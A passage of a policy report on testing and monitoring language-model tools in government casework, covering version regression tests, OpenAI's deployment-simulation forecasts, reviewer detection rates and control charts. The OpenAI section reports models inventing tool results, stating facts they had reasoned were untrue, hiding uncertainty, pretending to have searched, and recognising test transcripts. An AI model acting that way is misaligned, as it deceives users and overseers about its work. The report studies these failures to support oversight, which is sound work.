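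A result that could be due to chance doesn't prove that an update is safe. If the new version fixes 35 failures and introduces 35 others, the estimated change is zero, but the interval runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.6. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 2,700 cases. An agency should decide before the test how large a rise it would accept, and approve the new version only if the whole interval is below that limit.

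Now suppose that 40 cases go from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The failure rate is unchanged and z is zero, but the people in the first 40 cases would have been better off with the old version. Staff should read those cases, since they may have something in common. If the test set includes 50 Tigrinya interviews, of which 12 go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the failure rate for that group has risen by 20 percentage points. Some cases will also switch because results vary between runs, and running the old version twice shows how many to expect.

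A regression set made up of cases that the old version got wrong is useful for checking that known faults have gone, but it makes the new version look better than it is. Suppose the set holds 100 past failures, and 40 of them were chance failures that the old version would get right if asked again. A new version that is no better might fail on about 60, which looks like a 40% improvement. The agency can avoid this mistake by running both versions on the set before retiring the old one.

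Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on fresh cases as well as the permanent set. They also propose measuring the share of requests on which two versions take a different kind of action, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. Software can do this without human marking, so the measure would suit a public chatbot. But it would miss a wrong deadline if both versions answered the request. The paper is a proposal and includes no test results.

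### What has changed between recent versions

Chishti and colleagues compared seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on 25 programming requests that they ran by hand three to five times each. Code for logins and database queries stayed fairly stable. The models were less consistent when a request required a strict output format. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra information, Sonnet 4 wrote in the wrong programming language, and some models added explanations after being told to give only code. An agency that feeds extracted dates into a database could have the same problem, because its software may reject a correct date in an unexpected format.

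The study is too small to give failure rates, and some of its comparisons were between large and small models rather than successive versions. One piece of code from Sonnet 4 passed every test, but code from the same model failed one test the next day. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the model was changed without notice, though ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference just as well. As an example of drift without a version change, they also cite a well-known 2023 study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the 2023 study explicitly compared two versions.

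In a much larger OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases. The next table gives the rates of four of these behaviours per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
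| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

Only the last of these fell with every release, so an agency can't assume that a newer model is better in the respect it cares about. The figures also reflect changes in what people asked. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the standing instructions during that time. A GPT-5 model marked all the replies, so its errors affect every figure.

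### Replaying past conversations on a new model

Williams and colleagues collected these figures to test a way of predicting a new model's failure rates before release, which they call deployment simulation. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company says it has started using the method in its safety reviews. It works as follows:

1. Pick random points in recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to the user's latest message.
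2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any that matter to the list.
4. Fix the marking instructions and count how often each behaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, mark real conversations in the same way and compare.

The forecasts covered 20 behaviours for each of three releases. Across these 60 pairs, forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average. The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the older test did so in seven. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight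 of 14 cases, only slightly better than chance.

GPT-5.4 was the strictest test. The researchers fixed their final forecasts after its release but before they looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
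| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means that a model uses the web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a decrease from GPT-5.2 when the rate rose. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate.

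That assumption did well overall. The simulation beat it on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but the simulation's average score was no better, so the researchers' main hypothesis failed. The simulation won on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had really changed, but on only three of the other nine. It also beat the older test on six of the nine behaviours that both covered. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

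To find the source of the errors, researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Although the model was the same, some behaviours occurred at very different rates in the replay and the live service, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the live system closely enough. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An agency should therefore test a new version with the same software, settings and lookups that its staff will use.

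Like any random sample, a replay can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the limit at one in 200,000 messages. An agency that replays only 5,000 cases could miss much more common failures.

### What an agency could copy

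An agency could save a random sample of each month's prompts and the documents the system looked up, then run them through any proposed replacement model. The results would not depend on ChatGPT's mix of users. OpenAI's study left out business customers, API use, and conversations with attached files, and most government casework would fall into at least one of those groups.

A model is also less likely to recognise a test built from real cases, and recognising a test might change its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts came from tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

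A replay must not alter live records. If the system can update a claimant's file or send a letter, the agency has to simulate those steps. OpenAI did this for its internal coding assistant by having a second model generate the results, using the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time. Another model did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones. For a benefits system that only reads records, saved copies would probably be enough.

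Privacy is a harder problem. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Someone applying for asylum or benefits may have had no such choice, so the agency needs a legal basis for reusing the file and has to keep any copy as secure as the original. Removing names can also distort the test, as it did in the Canadian child-welfare study.

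Saved cases also become outdated. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models only 64% of the time. In benefits work, a change in the law can make a stored label wrong. The agency should date every case and give the model the rules that applied on that date. When a rule changes, the agency should add new labeled cases to test the new rule.

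Test cases can also leak into training data. If the agency publishes its regression set, or the provider trains on customers' prompts, a later model may have learned the answers. The contract should forbid such training, and the agency should keep the set private. The agency can look for leaks by comparing failure rates on old and fresh cases. Suppose the old version fails on 6% of the regression set and 8% of fresh cases, while the new version fails on 3% and 8%. The new version has improved only on cases it could have seen, so the agency should rely on the fresh ones.

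## How many of the model's errors do human reviewers catch?

In most public-sector uses, an official looks at the model's output before anyone acts on it. The remaining harm depends on how many errors the official catches and how many correct outputs the official makes worse. In a few experiments on tasks similar to public-sector work, reviewers missed many errors, and in some they did no better than the model alone.

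The residual failure rate is

tool failure rate × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − tool failure rate) × share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

If a tool fails on 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 60% of the failures and spoil 1% of the correct outputs, the share of finished work that is still wrong is

5% × 40% + 95% × 1% = 2.95%.

Reviewers introduced about a third of the errors that remain after review. Their mistakes matter more when the tool is more accurate. If the tool fails on only 1% of cases, the same reviewers leave 1.4% wrong, which is worse than no review. Review reduces the number of errors only when the tool's failure rate is above W / (D + W), where D is the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch and W is the share of its correct outputs that they make wrong. Here that threshold is about 1.6%. An agency might still want review below the threshold if the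 errors that people catch are more serious than the ones they add, so it should calculate the threshold separately for each level of severity.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who spots a failure also fixes it properly. W is usually lower than the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags a correct letter may read it again and leave it unchanged.

### Why the number of corrections is not enough

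Agencies often know how many outputs their staff corrected, but they can't calculate the detection rate from that number alone. Suppose reviewers correct 30 of 1,000 summaries and introduce no new errors. All three rows of this table are consistent with that result.

| Real failures | Corrected | Detection rate | Still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 |
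| 300 | 30 | 10% | 270 |

If corrections fall from 30 a month to ten, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely.

*Seeded errors*, which are known mistakes that a tester puts into reviewers' work, can tell these apart:

1. Take outputs that experts have confirmed are correct, and put one mistake into some of them.
2. Mix the altered and unaltered outputs into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are.
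3. Count the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, and the share of unaltered outputs that they wrongly change.
4. Take all of these outputs out again before they can affect anyone's case.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 46% to 72%. If they catch 120 of 200, it narrows to 53% to 67%. The result applies only to the kinds of error the tester seeded, and seeding obvious mistakes will make reviewers look better than they are. Seeding too many errors could have the same effect, because people who find a mistake in every fifth file will probably check more carefully than people who find one a month.

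The unaltered outputs are as important as the altered ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models 19 tasks in which they had to accept or reject a restaurant recommendation that was either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations. But the worst of them rejected 58% of the good ones, and 96% when the recommendation came with a detailed account of the checks behind it. A test with only bad recommendations would have given that model an almost perfect score. The evidence against each bad recommendation was on the screen, so the results are weak evidence about errors that a reviewer has to search for.

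### Automation bias and missing information

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 flight experiment in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

People seem to be more prone to automation bias when they are busy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributes the bias to how people divide their attention, and says they skip checks most when they have a lot to think about. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions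 when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias is hard to prove in practice because for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased outcome would have been. Tests with seeded errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer.

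*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI tools that look for security flaws in software, summarises research on two effects of automation bias. People act on wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer can easily make the second mistake when a summary leaves out an account of torture, because nothing in the summary prompts them to look for it.

Suppose a tool invents something in 2% of summaries and omits something important in 3%, and reviewers catch 80% of the inventions but only 30% of the omissions. The failures left after review are

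2% × 20% + 3% × 70% = 2.5%,

and omissions make up 84% of them. If the agency had seeded only inventions, it would have measured a detection rate of 80% and expected just 1% of summaries to be wrong. A seeded-error test for summaries therefore needs outputs from which the tester has deleted something.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. They spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

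In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had defects that should have reduced the award, and 32% needed an amended filing. In a random sample of just over 90 requests, six had the most serious defects, and the court did not reject any of the six on grounds that the audit covered. Because the court missed all six, its detection rate for these defects was probably below 40%.

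The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it outputs a judgment on whether the filing complies, a short explanation, and links to quotes or tables highlighted in the original document. They tested it on 66 law students who had 80 minutes of training from the project. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and the researchers randomly assigned which students got the assistant. Each group completed 204 case reviews. The reference labels were the majority view of three research assistants.

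Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent 26% less time on each. The next table shows what share of the defects in the filings each group caught.

| Requirement | Defects | Without the assistant | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request no larger than the original claim | 18 | 61% | 94% |
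| Balance owed | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

By these percentages, students caught 67 of 89 defects (75%) without the assistant and 75 (84%) with it. Six of the eight extra catches were on one requirement. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer wrongly failed filings. The published rates imply that students wrongly failed a valid filing on some requirement about 140 times without the assistant and about 75 times with it. That is a real gain, but it mainly helps creditors. Defendants benefit from the eight extra catches, which are too few to be sure that the assistant helps students find defects.

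Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were wrong on 11.6% without the assistant, the assistant alone was wrong on 7.3%, and the two together were wrong on 6.3%. Human review therefore lowered the assistant's error rate by only about one percentage point, a difference Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. They report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but the gain was so small that the students must also have overturned some of its correct recommendations. If they caught 60% of the mistakes, the formula implies that they overturned nearly 4% of the correct recommendations.

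Court staff know the work better than the students did but have less than half the time. The students also worked from a checklist that the court does not normally use, and they used the assistant for only one session. Reviewers may check its work less after months of seeing it get things right. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court that could show whether this happens.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

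*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefits work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP food benefits. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot suggestion with every question. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules.

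The chatbot's answers were real model outputs, but the researchers chose which ones to show so they could set its accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%. They picked the most plausible wrong suggestions available, so this was in effect a large test with seeded errors.

Without a chatbot, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. The questions were hard because the researchers had modelled them on mistakes that state agencies make. Caseworkers scored 57% with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with one that was 96% to 100% accurate. Even a chatbot in the lowest accuracy range helped on average, and caseworkers answered no more slowly with it.

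The next table shows what happened when the chatbot was wrong, which the average obscures. It covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to present.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

On the easy questions, three in four caseworkers knew the answer, but fewer than one in three answered correctly after seeing a wrong suggestion. There were only four of these questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

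Caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than the harm from wrong suggestions. The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. Caseworkers said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between accurate and inaccurate chatbots.

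The formula shows both sides of this. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 10% of questions like these 35. Using the bottom row of the table, the caseworkers would be wrong on

10% × 81% + 90% × 27% = 32%.

That error rate is more than three times the chatbot's own, but about half the 62% rate for caseworkers working without it. An agency could therefore see the human review as a success or a failure, depending on which rate it uses for comparison.

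The caseworkers could not look anything up, but at work they could open a policy manual. They also help applicants rather than decide claims. 37% of them failed an attention check, though the results were similar without them. The error rates in the test are still realistic. The chatbot that inspired the study got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a smaller set when it had to answer in its own words. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a separate test of SNAP questions, the best current model scores about 77%.

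Nava, which built the chatbot, reports an average accuracy improvement of 40% in the experiment (Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). This is a relative figure, close to the 21-point average gain divided by the 49% starting accuracy. Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, and use declined over time. The pilot summary does not include the number of errors caught in real cases.

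### Does more time to check help?

An obvious remedy is to give reviewers more time and let them look things up, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, such as that the model is probably right.

Researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

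After this research, the freelancers were right 74% of the time. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, and scored 73%. The people who caught some of the model's errors must have rejected about as many of its correct answers. On average, online research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among later recruits, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

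A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the other 106 participants. This is at most a hint that seeing the AI answer first holds back good researchers, because the group was small and not randomly assigned.

None of these people were specialists, and the model dates from 2023. An asylum caseworker can check a summary against the transcript, which is much easier than researching an unfamiliar legal question. The result is more relevant to policy search tools, where officials may not know the subject and the first page they find may seem to confirm the answer.

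### Which ways of presenting the output help?

The most promising evidence is for links to the source, but it is indirect. All the students who used the Los Angeles assistant had links, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the recommendations. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while explanations that let them check the evidence reduced that reliance. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work.

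That comparison is directly relevant to the asylum tool, whose users complained that its summaries did not show where each point came from. Adding links to the source would make invented statements easier to catch, but it would do little to reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link. Highlighting passages in the full transcript might help more with omissions, since the reader can still see the surrounding text.

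A second option is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Recchia and colleagues asked everyone for a first estimate in both of their studies, so they could not measure its effect, but it clearly did not make people independent. In their other study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after talking to a chatbot. On average, the probability they gave to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Recording a view first also requires reviewers to do much of the work themselves, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. An agency could reserve this step for a sample of cases or the most serious decisions.

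In the same study, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so another study needs to confirm the result.

There is little evidence that showing people the model's uncertainty helps them catch errors. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a large experiment with several kinds of uncertainty indicator on chatbot answers. The experiment measured how accurate people thought the answers were and how much they trusted them, not whether they caught the wrong ones. Gosciak and colleagues warn that a general caution may make people distrust correct answers too, and that confidence scores may not improve accuracy when the same questions are hard for both people and models.

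None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer, but the formula can estimate the effect of adding one. Suppose two people independently review every output of the earlier tool, which has a 5% failure rate, and each reviewer has a 60% detection rate and a 1% rate of wrong changes.

| Rule | Failures caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
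| Two, and either can make a change | 84% | 2% | 2.7% |
| Two, and both must agree to a change | 36% | 0.01% | 3.2% |
| Two, and a third person settles disagreements correctly | 84% | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Doubling the staff barely helps unless someone resolves the disagreements. The third person would have to look at only about 4% of outputs, though nobody would settle all of them correctly. A second reviewer also adds much less if both people skip the same step. Two officials who read only the summary will both miss the same omission. (Which cases deserve this much attention is a question for the next section.)

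### Does requiring human review make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules on human oversight can make matters worse. Many laws let a government use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision, on the assumption that this person will protect the public from the algorithm's mistakes. If people can't do that, the rule has what Green calls a "perverse effect". It eases scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing anything, because everyone can point to the human in charge.

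The counterargument is that well-designed review can work, and that banning AI tools would leave the public with the existing error rate, which is often worse than critics admit. In Los Angeles, court staff working without AI let through all six of the worst filings in the sample. Law students with a checklist and training did much better, and those who also had the AI assistant did better still. The caseworkers also gave more correct answers with a mediocre chatbot than with none.

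The experiments support Green's premise more than they support the reply. The gains in Los Angeles and among the caseworkers came from giving people a tool that was often right. They show that AI can help staff, but not that staff make up for the AI's failures, which the oversight rules assume. The students improved on their assistant by about one percentage point, the freelancers did not improve on GPT-4, and most caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion gave a wrong answer. The Home Office's view that its summaries did not affect asylum decisions is not evidence against this, because specialists had removed the bad summaries first.

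These experiments did not test Green's further claim that a human signature makes politicians and courts less critical of a poor tool. The claim is plausible wherever an agency answers questions about error rates by saying that a person makes the decision. If the asylum tool fails on 22% of summaries and caseworkers notice 60% of the failures, about 9% of cases would still go ahead with an undetected faulty summary. The 60% is a guess, since the Home Office has not published a detection rate. An agency that offers human review as its safeguard should measure that rate before launch by planting errors and having staff review at the speed they will have to work.

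## How should quality be monitored once a system is in use?

A test before launch covers one version of the model, one mix of cases and a group of reviewers who know that the tool is new. All of these can change within months, so an agency has to keep measuring quality for as long as it uses the tool. There is no accepted standard for doing this. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants repeatedly asked for guidance, and that one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

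The Home Office has described its monitoring of the asylum tools only in outline. Besides the expert tests and feedback inbox already mentioned, the department logs every question put to its tools, and analysts plan more evaluations "in due course", Norris told Parliament in April 2026. Before the summary tool's launch, Norris said "comprehensive monitoring" was in place, but described it as covering usage and impact, not errors. Norris gave no sample size, alarm level or rule for switching a tool off in any of these answers. Norris also gave no error rate for the search tool in April 2026, although Alsherif and Deen report that it had been in full use since July 2025.

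### A working design

Suppose an office uses a model to summarise 10,000 interviews a month, and caseworkers correct each summary before they rely on it. An audit team also compares some of the summaries with the transcripts, line by line. It gets its cases in three ways:

- It checks every case in which a mistake could do severe or irreversible harm, before anyone acts on the summary. Say there are 500 of these.
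- Software picks another 500 that look likely to go wrong, for example because two runs of the model disagree or the transcript is a poor scan.
- Software draws 400 at random from all 10,000, including cases that the team is already checking for other reasons.

The software should select cases for human review by how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is, as Abbas and colleagues propose. If one summary has a 10% chance of misspelling an employer's name and another has a 1% chance of omitting an account of violence, a system that used only the likelihood of error would send the first for review when it should send the second. They would also let the software pass a case to a person after the model has written its answer, for instance when the documents it used contradict one another.

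In the random cases, auditors mark the summary twice, first as the model wrote it and then as the caseworker left it. Suppose the model's version fails in 12 of the 400 cases, and caseworkers fix seven of those but introduce failures into two summaries that were acceptable. The tool failure rate is 3%, the residual failure rate is 1.75%, and the caseworkers' detection rate is 58%. The detection rate is based on only 12 failures, so its 95% interval runs from 32% to 81%. The office would need many months of audits, or seeded errors, to measure it precisely.

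### Why some of the cases must be random

Suppose the tool fails on 300 of the 10,000 summaries, a rate of 3%. Half of the failures are among the 1,000 cases that the team chose for their risk, and half are among the other 9,000. An office that checked only the chosen cases would find 150 failures. It would overestimate the rate at 15% if it divided by the cases checked, and underestimate it at 1.5% if it divided by the whole caseload.

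The chosen cases can also miss a change. If an update adds 200 failures among ordinary interviews, and the model makes the same mistake on every run, there is no disagreement for the software to flag. The chosen cases then look the same as last month, and only the random cases can show that the true rate has risen from 3% to 5%.

The office can get a better estimate by combining both kinds of check and weighting each group by its share of the caseload, as in any stratified sample. In this example, that narrows the margin of error from 1.7 percentage points to about 1.2 without additional checking, provided auditors apply the same standard to both.

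Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 publicly confirmed incidents involving AI and other software, and classed 53% as silent, meaning they were discovered only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, and it leaves out failures nobody has discovered, which means the true share of silent failures could be higher. Bajaj also discusses Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, which was not a language model. Auditors treated Horizon's figures as the truth, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches. Auditors of a language model would repeat that mistake if they read the summaries without the transcripts.

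### Control charts

The random sample will give a slightly different failure rate every month even if nothing has changed. A control chart shows how much variation to expect. For pass/fail results, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* sets the limits at

p ± 3√[p(1 − p)/n],

where p is the normal failure rate and n is the number of cases checked. With a normal rate of 3% and 400 cases, the office expects 12 failures, and the upper limit is 5.6%, or about 22 failures. It investigates if there are 23 or more.

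The limit is three standard deviations above normal, which keeps false alarms rare. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of one false alarm per 370 points for a chart with limits on both sides. For this office, chance alone would produce 23 or more failures in a month about once every 380 months.

However, the chart can miss real changes. If the failure rate doubles to 6%, the office should expect 24 failures a month, but it has only a 61% chance of finding at least 23 in the first month. The chance that two months pass without an alarm is 15%. If the rate rises by half, to 4.5%, the chart will take about seven months on average to raise an alarm.

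The office also needs a good estimate of the normal rate. If it uses one month's measurement of 3% when the true rate is 4%, it will get a false alarm about every 18 months. Six months of audits would estimate the rate to within about 0.7 of a percentage point. The chart shows only changes, so the office also needs a separate limit on the failure rate it will accept. Without one, a tool that failed on 22% of summaries every month would never raise an alarm if 22% were the normal rate.

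### Catching smaller changes with a CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from month to month. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a help page from a maker of statistical software, recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference value slightly above the normal count.
2. Each month, subtract the reference value from the number of failures and add the result to a running total.
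3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a fixed limit.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, advises setting the reference value halfway between the normal level and the level one wants to detect. A common choice is half a standard deviation above normal, which here is 13.7 failures. With the alarm limit at five standard deviations, or 17, a slow deterioration might look like this:

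| Month | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 19 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 14 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 18 | 18.5 (alarm) |

The ordinary chart would have stayed silent throughout, because no month reached 23.

The next table applies JMP's figures for the average wait before an alarm to this office, with one point on the chart per month.

| New failure rate | Ordinary chart | CUSUM |
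|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (no change) | 370 months | 465 months |
| 3.4% | 155 | 38 |
| 3.9% | 44 | 10 |
| 4.7% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 5.6% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small rises much faster than the ordinary chart and large ones slightly slower, so it makes sense to run both. JMP's figures assume that measurements follow a bell curve with a constant spread, which is only roughly true of failure counts. Their spread grows as failures become more common, so the ordinary chart would actually take about 26 months to detect a rise to 3.9%, still more than twice as long as the CUSUM.

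Lowering the CUSUM's limit to four standard deviations would cut the time needed to detect a 3.9% failure rate from about ten months to eight, but false alarms would come every 168 months instead of every 465. That is tolerable for one chart, but an office with 20 charts for different languages and types of failure would get a false alarm about every eight months instead of every 23. Staff who investigate too many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

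Existing statistical methods are enough for this monitoring. The international standard on CUSUM charts, ISO 7870-4, covers pass/fail data and rules for raising an alarm, according to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*.

### Staff reports, complaints and appeals

Most agencies already collect other signs of trouble, and these cost little to use. Each misses some errors in a predictable way.

| Signal | What it tends to miss |
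|---|---|
| Staff feedback inbox | Errors that staff did not notice or were too busy to report |
| Complaints | Errors that the person affected cannot see |
| Appeals | Errors in a person's favour, and people without advice, time or money |
| Overturned decisions | Cases that nobody appealed |

One participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automatic surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy. A fall in reports is as ambiguous as a fall in corrections, but the random audit can help explain it. If auditors find 12 failures and caseworkers had reported only one of them, caseworkers are reporting roughly a twelfth of failures.

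Appeals have a more serious bias, because people who never learn of an error cannot appeal against it. Suppose 100 people lose money in a year because the tool's summaries left something out. Forty realise what happened, 20 appeal and 15 win, so the agency sees 15 errors. If the local advice centre then closes and only 10 people appeal, the agency will see seven or eight, and its tool will appear to have improved.

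Asylum applicants are in a particularly weak position because the Home Office gives them no details of its tools, as Norris confirmed in April. They can appeal against a refusal, but they may have no way of knowing that a summary left out part of their interview. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported in March 2026 that the lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group think applicants could challenge decisions that involved AI. To do so, applicants would first have to find out that AI was used.

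An agency can learn little about the tool from even a successful appeal unless someone records why it succeeded. The tribunal may have heard new evidence or believed a witness whom the caseworker did not. The agency also has to connect the ruling to the original file. EIN reported in June that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had found significant gaps in data across the asylum system, but the Home Office and the courts service are working to link their systems.

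Complaints and appeals still help the agency discover new kinds of failure. A single letter from a claimant may reveal that the model confuses two benefits with similar names. The agency can then search its records for other cases of this failure and add it to the auditors' checklist.

### Late results and small groups

Some errors become visible only when a tribunal rules or a payment goes wrong, possibly a year after the decision. The agency may have replaced the model by then, so it should record each outcome under the month of the original decision. It should also compare months using the outcomes known after the same length of time. If tribunals eventually overturn 10% of refusals but issue only a fifth of those rulings within three months, refusals made three months ago will show an overturn rate of 2%, which could look like a dramatic improvement over earlier months.

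An overall chart can also hide a sharp rise in failures in a small group. Suppose interviews in Tigrinya make up 2% of the caseload, and their failure rate rises from 3% to 15%. The overall rate rises only from 3% to 3.24%, if other interviews still fail at 3%. A random monthly sample of 400 contains about eight Tigrinya interviews, too few for a useful chart. If auditors check 30 more each month and add up the results every quarter, they should find about 17 failures, compared with three or four at the old rate. They need to leave the extra interviews out of the main chart or give them less weight.

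### What to log

Each case needs a record of:

- the model version, settings and exact prompt;
- the documents that the system used, and whether it cut any of them short;
- the model's original output;
- the caseworker's changes;
- how the case was chosen for checking, if it was.

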